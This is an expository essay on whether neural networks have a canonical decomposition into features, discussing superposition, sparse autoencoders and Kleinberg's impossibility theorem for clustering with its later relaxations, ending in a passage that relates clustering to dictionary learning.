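# Whether a Neural Network Has a Canonical Decomposition into Features

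## What would make a decomposition canonical

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of them, without any record of what they do. To work this out, researchers usually begin by breaking the network into parts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this step before describing the parts and checking the descriptions, and ask how best to carve a network "at its joints".

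A decomposition of a network into features would be canonical if the network determined it uniquely, leaving the researcher to choose only the features' names and order. A network may have no natural divisions, or several incompatible sets of them. Only some mathematical objects have a unique decomposition, and it is far from obvious whether a network is one of them.

### Neurons and superposition

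A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list, and in a large language model it has thousands of dimensions. Most language models are transformers, which keep one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and update it by addition. Attention heads add information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add the result of a calculation on the token's own vector. A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation, though many authors use the word only where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, such as inside an MLP.

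Neurons seem like the obvious units for a decomposition, and some work well. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else. Most neurons are harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an Inception network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that layers are not clean units either, since some representations seem to extend across several of them.

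The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For now, a feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as being in Korean. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to observe superposition. One was trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then restore them using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

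*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple example with two features in a single dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads a positive h as the first feature, a negative h as the second and zero as neither is wrong only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². Each feature's mean squared error is therefore p², which is a fraction p/(1 − p) of its variance, or about 1% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. In this example, what the layer can be said to contain depends on which decoders are allowed.

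A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In high dimensions, a network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. The network can tolerate this interference if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

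However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

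### Features as directions

The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts every function of the input, so "cat plus car" is a feature alongside cat and car. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any unnamed chemical structure a protein-folding model may have learned. They preferred the third, which counts properties that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. Four years later, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) still listed neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit as things researchers call features.

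The question is hard partly because "feature" can mean either a pattern inside the network or the property that the pattern represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls this an ambiguity between vehicle and content. It is safest to use "feature" only for the property, and to say that the network usually represents it by a direction. Barez and colleagues ask for more than correlation between the direction and the property. Activity along the direction should predict the property, and changing that activity should change behaviour connected with the property.

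The claim that directions are the right vehicle is the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

or f(x) = Az(x) for short. Here f(x) is the activation for input x, each aᵢ is a fixed direction (a column of the matrix A), and zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present. A headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon would have positive values for tennis, for each player, for England and for a decisive victory, and zeros almost everywhere else. The list of directions is a dictionary. Its size is M, the number of entries, and its description length is K, the largest number of entries that any one input needs.

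Under superposition, M exceeds the number of dimensions, so the dictionary A maps some nonzero vector n to zero. The coefficients z and z + n then give the same activation, and the equation alone cannot determine which is correct. If the directions are suitably spread out and K is small, only one sparse z fits. But this argument assumes that A is known, and in a trained network it is not. Proving that the activations also determine A is harder, but Peng and colleagues do so under certain conditions.

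Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. Its weak form, that some concepts correspond to directions, has good support. Researchers can often detect a concept with a simple linear test, and can steer a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The strong form, that all concepts work this way, faces counterexamples. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which the language model GPT-2-small places the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. The natural unit in this case may be the whole plane, with any single direction capturing only part of it.

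A smaller complication is that a feature can have two different directions, one for writing and one for reading, so "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility using two example features, cat and happy. The network writes them along directions that are not perpendicular. A later layer can still read each one perfectly if its reading direction is perpendicular to the direction that writes the other.

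While features describe what a network represents, a circuit describes how it computes. A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph that a researcher takes to carry out one behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads and MLPs, or they may be features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Barez and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together let the model learn from patterns earlier in the same text. Any arbitrariness in the choice of features carries over to a circuit whose nodes are features.

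### Sparse autoencoders

To estimate an unknown dictionary, most researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from few ingredients. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the usual form. Write v for an activation. An encoder turns it into a longer vector u, and a decoder turns u back into an approximation v̂:

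u = σ(W_enc v + b_enc)

v̂ = W_dec u + b_dec

The function σ keeps the entries of u non-negative and, with training, mostly zero. Each entry, together with its column in W_dec, is a latent, and the columns of W_dec are the learned dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λS(u)

The squared error measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs its input, the penalty S encourages sparsity, and λ sets the balance between them. A common choice for S is the sum of the entries of u, but the autoencoder can lower this sum without becoming sparser by shrinking the entries and lengthening the dictionary columns to match. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every column at one. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

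A latent belongs to the autoencoder and a feature belongs to the network under study, so whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to get names like "Arabic script".

Bricken and colleagues popularised this method early on. They trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. Larger dictionaries gave finer distinctions, and the team conjectured that with no limit on size the procedure would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise more coarsely. If so, the choice of dictionary size affects only how much detail the decomposition shows.

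Making a dictionary larger and sparser could lead to canonical features only if something determines where to stop. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the process otherwise ends with one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every data point without explaining any of them. A perfect score on the training objective therefore cannot by itself identify the true features, if there are any.

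### Two senses of the word

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no variants, a complete set leaves out no feature that the network needs, and an atomic set has no unit that divides into smaller ones. They illustrate atomicity with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might hold six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might hold nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

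The usual loss is lower for a dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination of color and shape, than for one of six, with a latent for each color and each shape. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one and that the activation for a blue square is their sum. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it with two latents at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary needs only its "blue square" latent, whose direction must also have length one, at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the sparser dictionary has the lower loss even though its latents are less atomic. In experiments on two language models, Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gave units that were unique, complete and atomic, and they were unsure whether such units exist.

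Mathematicians call an answer canonical if the object determines it without any arbitrary choice. The prime factors of 60 are the standard example. Starting from 6 × 10 or from 4 × 15 leads to the same primes, 2, 2, 3 and 5, apart from their order. The coordinates of a point in the plane are not canonical, because they depend on the choice of a basis, a pair of directions to measure along. A point with coordinates 3 and 1 in the basis (1, 0) and (0, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1 in the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both bases describe every point, and no property of the plane makes one better than the other.

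The prime factors satisfy Leask and colleagues' definition as well. A basis of the plane is complete, and its members are as small as directions get, so it fails the definition only because it is not unique. The two senses of "canonical" differ for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most after that, and so on. Unless there are exact ties, the data determine every component except for its sign. The result is canonical in the mathematician's sense, but it can still be uninformative, because a component may mix several unrelated features and the method can never return more directions than there are dimensions.

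The example also shows that "the object" must be specified. Principal components depend on the texts that produced the activations, and Peng and colleagues count that sensitivity against them. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general web-style text mostly lacked good latents for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat transcripts had them. A dictionary might be canonical only for a network together with a particular body of text, dictionary size and penalty, whereas the decomposition of 60 depends only on the number itself.

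### Three questions

People who say that a decomposition is the right one may be answering any of three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

Once someone has stated the criteria, whether one decomposition meets them better than every other is a matter for proof. There may be no single best decomposition, either because many tie or because the criteria conflict. Conflict is a real possibility. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, who later co-wrote *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that no clustering method can satisfy three natural requirements at once.

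A best decomposition could exist without a given method finding it. Even when the dictionary is known, computing the exact sparse coefficients for an activation is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A sparse autoencoder approximates them with little compute. When two runs of it disagree, the cause may be the training or the lack of a single best decomposition, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

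One possible criterion is whether the model itself uses the decomposition. Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the model cannot access, since a single layer of a network certainly does not solve NP-hard problems. They also saw that an autoencoder trained on activations could learn structure in the text that doesn't affect what the network does. To check whether the model used a particular latent, they tested one that responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they set the latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse, which is good evidence that the latent tracks something the model uses. They nonetheless stayed agnostic on whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description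 after the fact.

Shi and colleagues propose a scale of claims about features that separates recovering a direction from showing that the network relies on it. Showing reliance does not establish uniqueness. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures in the same model, such as curved surfaces, may also carry refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes more generally that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and are underdetermined as mechanisms. An intervention can show that a part matters to the model without showing whether the model's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world, contains that part or only something that overlaps with it.

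## Kleinberg's impossibility theorem for clustering

Clustering means dividing a set of objects into groups whose members resemble one another. There is no agreed definition of a correct clustering, and methods built on different principles often divide the same data differently. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) lists three properties that a reasonable method should have and proves that no method can have all three.

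### The three requirements

Take a set of n ≥ 2 points. The only information about them is a distance function d, which gives a positive number d(i, j) = d(j, i) for every pair of distinct points. The theorem holds whether or not the distances are required to obey the triangle inequality. A partition divides the points into non-empty clusters so that each point belongs to exactly one. For example, {12|34} is the partition of four points into the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}. One partition refines another if each of its clusters lies inside a cluster of the other. For example, {12|3|4} refines {12|34}.

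A clustering function f takes a distance function and returns a partition f(d). Kleinberg's requirements are:

- Scale-invariance: f(αd) = f(d) for every distance function d and every positive number α.
- Richness: for every partition Γ of the points, there is some d with f(d) = Γ.
- Consistency: if f(d) = Γ, and d′ is a distance function with d′(i, j) ≤ d(i, j) for points in the same cluster of Γ and d′(i, j) ≥ d(i, j) for points in different clusters, then f(d′) = Γ.

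Scale-invariance means that switching from metres to feet does not change the clustering. Richness excludes methods that rule out some clusterings regardless of the data, for instance by fixing the number of clusters. The idea behind consistency is that moving the members of each cluster closer together and the clusters further apart only strengthens the case for the original clustering Γ. We call such a change a strengthening of Γ.

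### Any two of the three

Kleinberg used single-linkage, an old clustering method, to show that any two of the requirements are compatible. The method joins the closest pair of points, then the next closest, and so on. Points connected by a chain of joins form a cluster. The method needs a stopping rule because it would otherwise put every point into one cluster.

One rule is to stop when k clusters remain. The result depends only on the order of the distances (with ties broken in a fixed way), so the rule is scale-invariant. It is also consistent, because the pairs whose joins built the clusters come before every pair that crosses between clusters, and shrinking distances within clusters or increasing distances between them cannot reverse that order. It is not rich, because it always returns k clusters.

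A second rule is to join every pair of points at distance r or less. This rule is rich because any given partition can be obtained by setting the distances within its clusters to r and all the others to 2r. It is consistent because a strengthening never increases a distance within a cluster and never brings a pair from different clusters within r. But it is not scale-invariant, because multiplying every distance by a large enough number puts every point in its own cluster.

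The third rule is to join every pair of points whose distance is at most a fraction α of the largest distance, where α is less than 1. This rule is scale-invariant and rich for three or more points. (With only two points, no rule can be both, because all distance functions are multiples of one another.) *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, a page of online notes, gives an example in which the rule breaks consistency. If all distances are 1, no pair qualifies and every point is its own cluster. Stretching one distance to 1/α only moves separate clusters further apart, so consistency requires the partition to stay the same. But the stretch raises the threshold to 1, and all the points merge into one cluster.

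Each rule has a parameter that the distances do not determine. Suppose points 1 and 2 are 0.25 apart, points 3 and 4 are 0.25 apart, and every other distance is 1. Stopping at k = 2 clusters gives {12|34}, joining pairs within r = 1 gives {1234}, and joining pairs within α = 0.2 times the largest distance gives {1|2|3|4}.

### Why no method has all three

Kleinberg derived the theorem from a stronger result. If a method is scale-invariant and consistent, none of the partitions it can return refines another. Mathematicians call a collection with this property an antichain.

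The first step of the proof uses only consistency. Suppose f(d) = Γ for some d. Let a be at most the shortest distance between two points in the same cluster of Γ, and let b be greater than a and at least the longest distance between two points in different clusters. If a distance function has all its within-cluster distances at most a and all its between-cluster distances at least b, it is a strengthening of d, so f returns Γ for it too. We then say that a and b force Γ.

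Now suppose that f is scale-invariant as well, and that it can return both a partition Γ₁ and a different partition Γ₀ that refines it. Let a₀ and b₀ force Γ₀, and let a₁ and b₁ force Γ₁. Build a distance function with three values:

- a₀a₁/b₀ for points in the same cluster of Γ₀,
- a₁ for points in the same cluster of Γ₁ but different clusters of Γ₀,
- b₁ for points in different clusters of Γ₁.

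Since a₀ is less than b₀, the first value is below a₁. All distances within the clusters of Γ₁ are therefore at most a₁ and all others are b₁, so f must return Γ₁. Multiplying every distance by b₀/a₁ changes the three values to a₀, b₀ and b₀b₁/a₁, the last of which exceeds b₀. Distances within the clusters of Γ₀ are then a₀ and all others are at least b₀, so f must return Γ₀. This is a contradiction, because scale-invariance requires f to return the same clustering both times and Γ₀ differs from Γ₁.

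The impossibility theorem follows because a rich method can return every partition, including the one with a single cluster and the one that puts each point in its own cluster, and the second refines the first.

An example with four points illustrates the argument. Suppose a consistent method returns {12|34} whenever the distances within the two pairs are at most 1 and the cross distances are at least 2, and returns {1234} whenever all distances are at most 1. Single-linkage with r = 1 is such a method. If the within-pair distances are 0.25 and the cross distances are 1, the method returns {1234}. Doubling every distance makes them 0.5 and 2, so the method returns {12|34}. The clustering has changed although only the unit of measurement is different, so the method is not scale-invariant.

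The antichain result also shows how far a scale-invariant and consistent method must fall short of richness. Four points have 15 partitions, and the largest antichain among them consists of the 7 partitions into two clusters. Such a method can therefore return at most 7 of the 15 partitions.

### What the theorem says about data

The theorem concerns methods that must handle every possible distance function, so it does not imply that any particular dataset lacks structure. The four points in the example form two tight pairs some distance apart, and {12|34} and {1234} both describe this structure correctly at different levels of detail. The contradiction arises because a clustering function must choose one level and the requirements restrict how it can choose across different inputs.

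Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the impossibility is largely an artefact of Kleinberg's formalism. Their work supports this well, since small changes to the formalism remove the contradiction, although most of these changes leave some choice to the user. They report that people often take the theorem to mean that nobody can define clustering or develop a general theory of it, and they reject this reading.

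The opposite inference, that data has structure because a method outputs clusters, also fails. Kłopotek and Kłopotek (2018), in *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior*, point out that Kleinberg's definition implicitly assumes that a clustering function always returns a clustering, even when there are no clusters. For example, single-linkage with k = 2 divides four equidistant points into two groups, although the distances do not favour any division.

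### Doubts about consistency

Most critics of the theorem blame consistency. Ackerman and Ben-David illustrate the problem with data in six clear clusters. A strengthening can push the clusters apart unevenly, leaving three widely separated groups of two. The six clusters may be as good as before, but three clusters now describe the data better. Consistency prohibits the change of answer because it requires that no other partition overtake the original, not just that the original stay good.

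Uneven shrinking causes the same problem inside a cluster. In *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering*, Strazzeri and Sánchez-García (2018) observe that a strengthening can shrink the distances within each of two parts of a cluster without limit while the distance between the parts stays the same. A consistent method must still return the undivided cluster, however clear the division becomes.

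Kleinberg proved that two popular methods, k-means and k-median, are not consistent. Both choose k centres and assign each point to the nearest one. For example, let four points be at distance 1 from one another, and a fifth at distance 1.2 from each of them. With k = 2, k-median picks the two points that minimise the total distance from the other points to their nearest centre. The fifth point and any one of the four give a total of 3, while two of the four give 3.2, so the fifth point forms a cluster of its own. Now divide the four into two pairs and shrink the distance within each pair to 0.1. This is a strengthening, but k-median now picks one centre in each pair, which gives a total of 1.4 against 2.1 for the old choice, so the fifth point joins one of the pairs.

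Since k-means also fixes the number of clusters, it violates two of Kleinberg's three axioms, and Kłopotek and Kłopotek find it odd that such a widely used method should not count as clustering. Ackerman and Ben-David argue more generally that axioms for a concept should hold for its standard examples, and that each of Kleinberg's fails for some natural clustering method.

Kłopotek and Kłopotek cite a proof by Ackerman and colleagues that scale-invariance and richness conflict with either half of consistency alone. Suppose we require only that lengthening distances between clusters leaves the clustering unchanged, and that for some d the method puts every point in its own cluster. All distances are then between clusters, so the method must give the same answer for every distance function that is larger than d for every pair of points. Any distance function exceeds d once it is multiplied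 by a big enough number, so a scale-invariant method would separate all the points whatever the data, which violates richness. If we instead require only that shrinking distances within clusters leaves the clustering unchanged, the same argument works in reverse, starting from a single cluster that contains every point.

Kłopotek and Kłopotek also object that many strengthenings are impossible for points in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, where contracting one cluster tends to change its distances to the others. This is a fair criticism of consistency as a description of real data, but the impossibility remains, because Kleinberg's proof needs only tight groups nested inside larger groups, and these fit even on a line if the distances within each level may vary.

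### Weaker requirements

Kleinberg proposed a weaker condition, refinement-consistency, under which a strengthening may split clusters but not merge or rearrange them. It still conflicts with richness and scale-invariance, but only because richness includes the partition that puts each point in its own cluster. That partition's only refinement is itself, so the argument about lengthening distances still applies. Near-richness requires every partition except this one to be possible.

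Single-linkage meets the relaxed requirements if it joins every pair of points whose distance is at most c times the shortest distance, for some fixed c of at least 1. The shortest distance lies within a cluster, so a strengthening cannot lengthen it. The threshold therefore stays the same or falls, and no new join can connect two clusters. Full richness is possible under a still weaker condition, that one of the two partitions must refine the other. For three or more points, the same method achieves this if it is changed to separate all the points when every distance is equal.

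Zadeh and Ben-David (2009) left consistency unchanged and made the number of clusters, k, an input. Richness then applies only to partitions into k clusters. None of these partitions refines another, so the antichain result no longer rules out meeting all three requirements, and single-linkage stopped at k clusters meets them. The user has to supply k, which is often the most uncertain part of the answer.

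Ackerman and Ben-David restated the axioms for quality measures, which score a given partition of the data instead of choosing one. In their version of consistency, a strengthening must not worsen the original partition's score, but other partitions' scores may improve more. Richness requires every partition to score best under some distance function, except the one with a single cluster and the one that puts every point in its own cluster. One of their measures, weakest link, connects each pair of points in the same cluster by the chain within that cluster whose longest step is shortest. It divides the longest step in any of these chains by the shortest distance between clusters, so lower scores are better.

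For the four points with distances 0.25 and 1, the partition {12|34} scores 0.25 and {12|3|4} scores 1. If the distance between points 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.01, the score of {12|34} stays at 0.25, as their consistency allows, but the score of {12|3|4} falls to 0.04. A rule that always picked the best-scoring partition would therefore change its answer, which violates Kleinberg's consistency. The antichain result implies the same for any scale-invariant measure that is rich in their sense, at least with four or more points. Quality measures avoid the contradiction because they score partitions without selecting one.

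Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, do make the choice, but require consistency only when the natural number of clusters stays the same. If OPTₖ is the lowest cost of any partition into k clusters under a given cost function, the natural number is the k between 2 and n − 1 that maximises OPTₖ₋₁/OPTₖ. Going from k − 1 to k clusters then reduces the cost by the largest factor. For single-linkage, the cost is the total length of the joins. In the four-point example, one, two and three clusters cost 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The ratios are 3 for two clusters and 2 for three, so the method returns {12|34}. After the distance between points 1 and 2 shrinks to 0.01, the ratios are about 4.8 and 26, and the method returns {12|3|4}. The refined axiom allows this because the natural number of clusters has changed.

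Cohen-Addad and colleagues proved that single-linkage always satisfies their version of the axioms. They proved the same for k-means only on well-separated data, where every point is more than 5.3 times as close to its own centre as to any other and no cluster is more than one and a half times as large as another. Even when clusters are very well separated, k-means can violate Kleinberg's original consistency axiom. Their result explains part of the success of k-means, but the natural number of clusters depends on the chosen cost function and on using the largest ratio as the criterion.

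Strazzeri and Sánchez-García kept the definition of a clustering function and restricted the strengthenings instead. In their monotonic consistency, every change follows a single increasing function η that never brings two numbers closer together. A distance x between clusters becomes η(x), and a distance x within a cluster becomes η⁻¹(x). Pairs within a cluster that were equally far apart therefore remain so, and differences between distances within a cluster cannot grow, so a strengthening cannot create divisions inside a uniform cluster. Their method, Morse clustering, satisfies monotonic consistency, scale-invariance and richness. Of the ways to avoid the impossibility so far, this one stays closest to Kleinberg's formulation, and it supports the view that the uneven changes cause the conflict.

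### Hierarchies

The four-point contradiction disappears if a method may return both levels. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton et al., 2026) studies methods that return a hierarchy instead of a partition. A hierarchy is a collection of clusters that includes the whole set and each single point, and in which any two clusters are either nested or disjoint. For the four points, it can contain {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, and doubling the distances gives no reason to change it.

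Kuroda and colleagues' axioms follow Kleinberg's closely, and scale-invariance is unchanged. Richness requires that, for every partition, some distance function produces a hierarchy containing all the partition's clusters. Consistency requires a hierarchy that contains all the clusters of a partition to still contain them after any strengthening of that partition, though new clusters may appear inside the old ones. A fourth axiom, permutation invariance, requires that renumbering the points changes only the numbers in the answer. Kuroda and colleagues call a method admissible if it satisfies all four axioms, and they proved that uncountably many admissible methods exist for four or more points.

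One family of them uses a margin η, where 0 < η ≤ 1. A set of points counts as a cluster if its largest internal distance, divided by the smallest distance from a member to a point outside the set, is less than η. In the four-point example this ratio is 0.25 for {1, 2}, so the method returns that pair if η is 0.3 but not if η is 0.2. Different margins give different methods, and all are admissible.

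Single-linkage is also admissible if it merges all tied clusters together. The usual version merges only two at a time, so with three interchangeable points it must merge an arbitrary pair, which violates permutation invariance. Several other standard methods, including complete linkage, fail consistency. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members. Let d(1, 2) = d(1, 3) = 6, d(2, 3) = 4, d(3, 4) = 5 and d(1, 4) = d(2, 4) = 8. Complete linkage merges points 2 and 3, then adds point 1 to form {1, 2, 3}. Shortening d(1, 2) to 3 should only strengthen that cluster, but the method now merges 1 with 2, and then 3 with 4, so {1, 2, 3} never appears.

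Admissible methods can differ a good deal in how much they report. Kuroda and colleagues give an example with five points. The distances from point 1 to points 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Those from point 2 to points 3, 4 and 5 are 4, 5 and 6, those from point 3 to points 4 and 5 are 5 and 6, and points 4 and 5 are 7 apart. Apart from the whole set and the single points, the methods return these clusters:

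| Method | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Single-linkage | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 5} |
| Every member closer to all other members than to any outsider | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Margin rule with η = 1 | {1, 2} |
| Margin rule with η = ½ | none |

The margin rule rejects {1, 2, 3} because points 2 and 3 are 4 apart, while point 5 is 3 from point 1. For every distance function, each method in the table returns all the clusters that the methods below it return, so it refines them.

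Kuroda and colleagues proved that no admissible method refines all the others. Such a method would have been a natural candidate for the canonical one. Their proof uses a method by Bryant and Berry (2001). This method accepts a set as a cluster if, for every split of the set into parts U and V and every group Z of points outside the set, the average of min(d(u, z), d(v, z)) − d(u, v) over all u in U, v in V and z in Z is positive. Applying this test to the distances raised to any positive power also gives an admissible method.

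A small example shows how two such methods can conflict. Suppose points 2 and 3 are 4 units apart. Point 1 is 8 from point 2 and 11.9 from point 3, point 4 is 10 from both, and points 1 and 4 are 15 apart. On plain distances, point 1 is closer to the pair on average, at 9.95 against 10, so the test returns {1, 2, 3}. On squared distances, point 4 is closer, at 100 against about 102.8, so the test returns {2, 3, 4}. These clusters overlap without being nested, so no hierarchy contains both, and no method refines both versions. The axioms don't determine whether to square the distances. Kuroda and colleagues proved that any two different powers conflict for some data. So there are uncountably many admissible methods that cannot be refined further, and no hierarchical method can reconcile any two of them.

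Every admissible method still has a margin η, perhaps very small, such that the method returns every cluster that the margin rule with η returns. When all the clusters of a partition are well separated, the proof is much like the first step of Kleinberg's. By richness, the method returns those clusters for some distance function. By consistency, it also returns them for every distance function with short enough distances within the clusters and long enough distances between them, and by scale-invariance only the ratio of these distances matters. The full theorem also covers a single well-separated cluster among otherwise disordered points.

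Any finite collection of admissible methods therefore shares a set of well-separated clusters, which one can find by using the smallest of the methods' margins. All admissible methods together share only the whole set and the single points, because for any other cluster, however well separated, some margin is small enough to exclude it.

Kuroda and colleagues considered one more axiom, which changes this. Some distance functions, called ultrametrics, satisfy u(x, y) ≤ max(u(x, z), u(z, y)) for all x, y and z, and they already encode exactly one hierarchy. The axiom requires a method to return that hierarchy whenever the input is an ultrametric. Uncountably many methods still qualify and still conflict, but they now all return at least the clusters of the margin rule with η = 1, which are the sets whose largest internal distance is smaller than any distance from a member to an outsider. Under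 the stronger axioms, every set of data therefore has a definite smallest hierarchy that every qualifying method includes in its output.

This common core is sensitive to noise. If all distances equal 1 and one of them falls by a ten-billionth, the two points at that distance become a cluster. A margin slightly below 1 prevents this, but the method then fails to recover the hierarchy of some ultrametrics.

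Stronger axioms can pick out a single method. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010) proved that single-linkage is the only hierarchical method satisfying their axioms, which also constrain the heights at which clusters merge and relate results across data sets of different sizes. Kuroda and colleagues showed that if only the ranking of the distances may affect the result, the number of admissible methods is finite for any given number of points. Both results depend on requirements that Kleinberg did not impose and that a user could reasonably reject.

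Many applications need a partition, which requires cutting the hierarchy at some level. A hierarchical method combined with a cutting rule is a clustering function in Kleinberg's sense, so no cutting rule can make it scale-invariant, rich and consistent all at once.

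## Whether the clustering theorem carries over to features

Kleinberg's theorem is about methods that divide points into groups, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of several dictionary entries. The two tasks are the same when each activation may use only one entry, so the theorem applies directly in that case. It does not extend to dictionaries in general. Nobody appears to have published a version for features or circuits, so the translation of the axioms and the worked examples below are our own reasoning, except where we cite another work.

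### Clusters as one-entry dictionaries

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, describe clustering as an extreme kind of sparse representation, in which each data point uses a single dictionary entry with coefficient 1. Points that share an entry form a cluster, and the entry is its centre. K-means fits such a dictionary by alternately assigning points to centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Aharon and colleagues' algorithm, K-SVD, alternates in the same way but allows several entries per point, with any coefficients.

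K-means uses only the distances between points. It minimises the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. For a cluster of n points, this total equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs in the cluster, divided by n. A method that picks the one-entry dictionary with the lowest total is therefore a clustering function in Kleinberg's sense, and it cannot be scale-invariant, rich and consistent all at once.

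Suppose the method also chooses the number of entries, with a penalty of λ for each. Let four points lie on a line at 0, 0.25, 1 and 1.25, and let λ = 2. The table gives the lowest objective value for each number of entries, before and after a change of units doubles every distance.

| Entries | Squared error | Cost | Cost after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0625 | 3.0625 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 4.0625 | 4.25 |
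| 3 | 0.03125 | 6.03125 | 6.125 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The method chooses one entry in the original units and two in the new units, because the errors quadruple while λ, which has units of squared length, stays the same. In the original units, adding a second entry reduces the error by 1, and splitting either pair reduces it by a further 1/32. The method therefore returns the two pairs when λ is between 1/32 and 1, four single points when λ is below 1/32, and a single cluster when λ is above 1.

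We could make the method scale-invariant by setting λ to a fixed fraction of the total squared deviation from the mean. Any fraction between about 0.03 and 0.94 then gives the two pairs in any units. But the fraction is as arbitrary as λ was, and by Kleinberg's theorem, the new method must fail one of the other two requirements.

With a fixed λ, the method satisfies Kleinberg's richness condition but not his consistency condition. Let λ = 3 and let four points all be 2 apart. The objective is 9 with one entry and at least 10 with more, so the method puts all four points in one cluster. Now shrink the distance within each of two pairs to 0.2, with the other distances unchanged. Consistency requires the single cluster to remain, because the change only shrinks distances within it. But the objective is now 7.02 with one entry and 6.04 with two, so the method no longer returns a single cluster.

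### When the coefficient can vary

Aharon and colleagues also mention a variant of clustering in which the single coefficient may vary. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) treats this as a step from clustering towards general dictionaries. If entries have length one and coefficients may be negative, a signed version of K-means assigns each point to the entry with the largest absolute response, then updates each entry to the normalised signed mean of its points.

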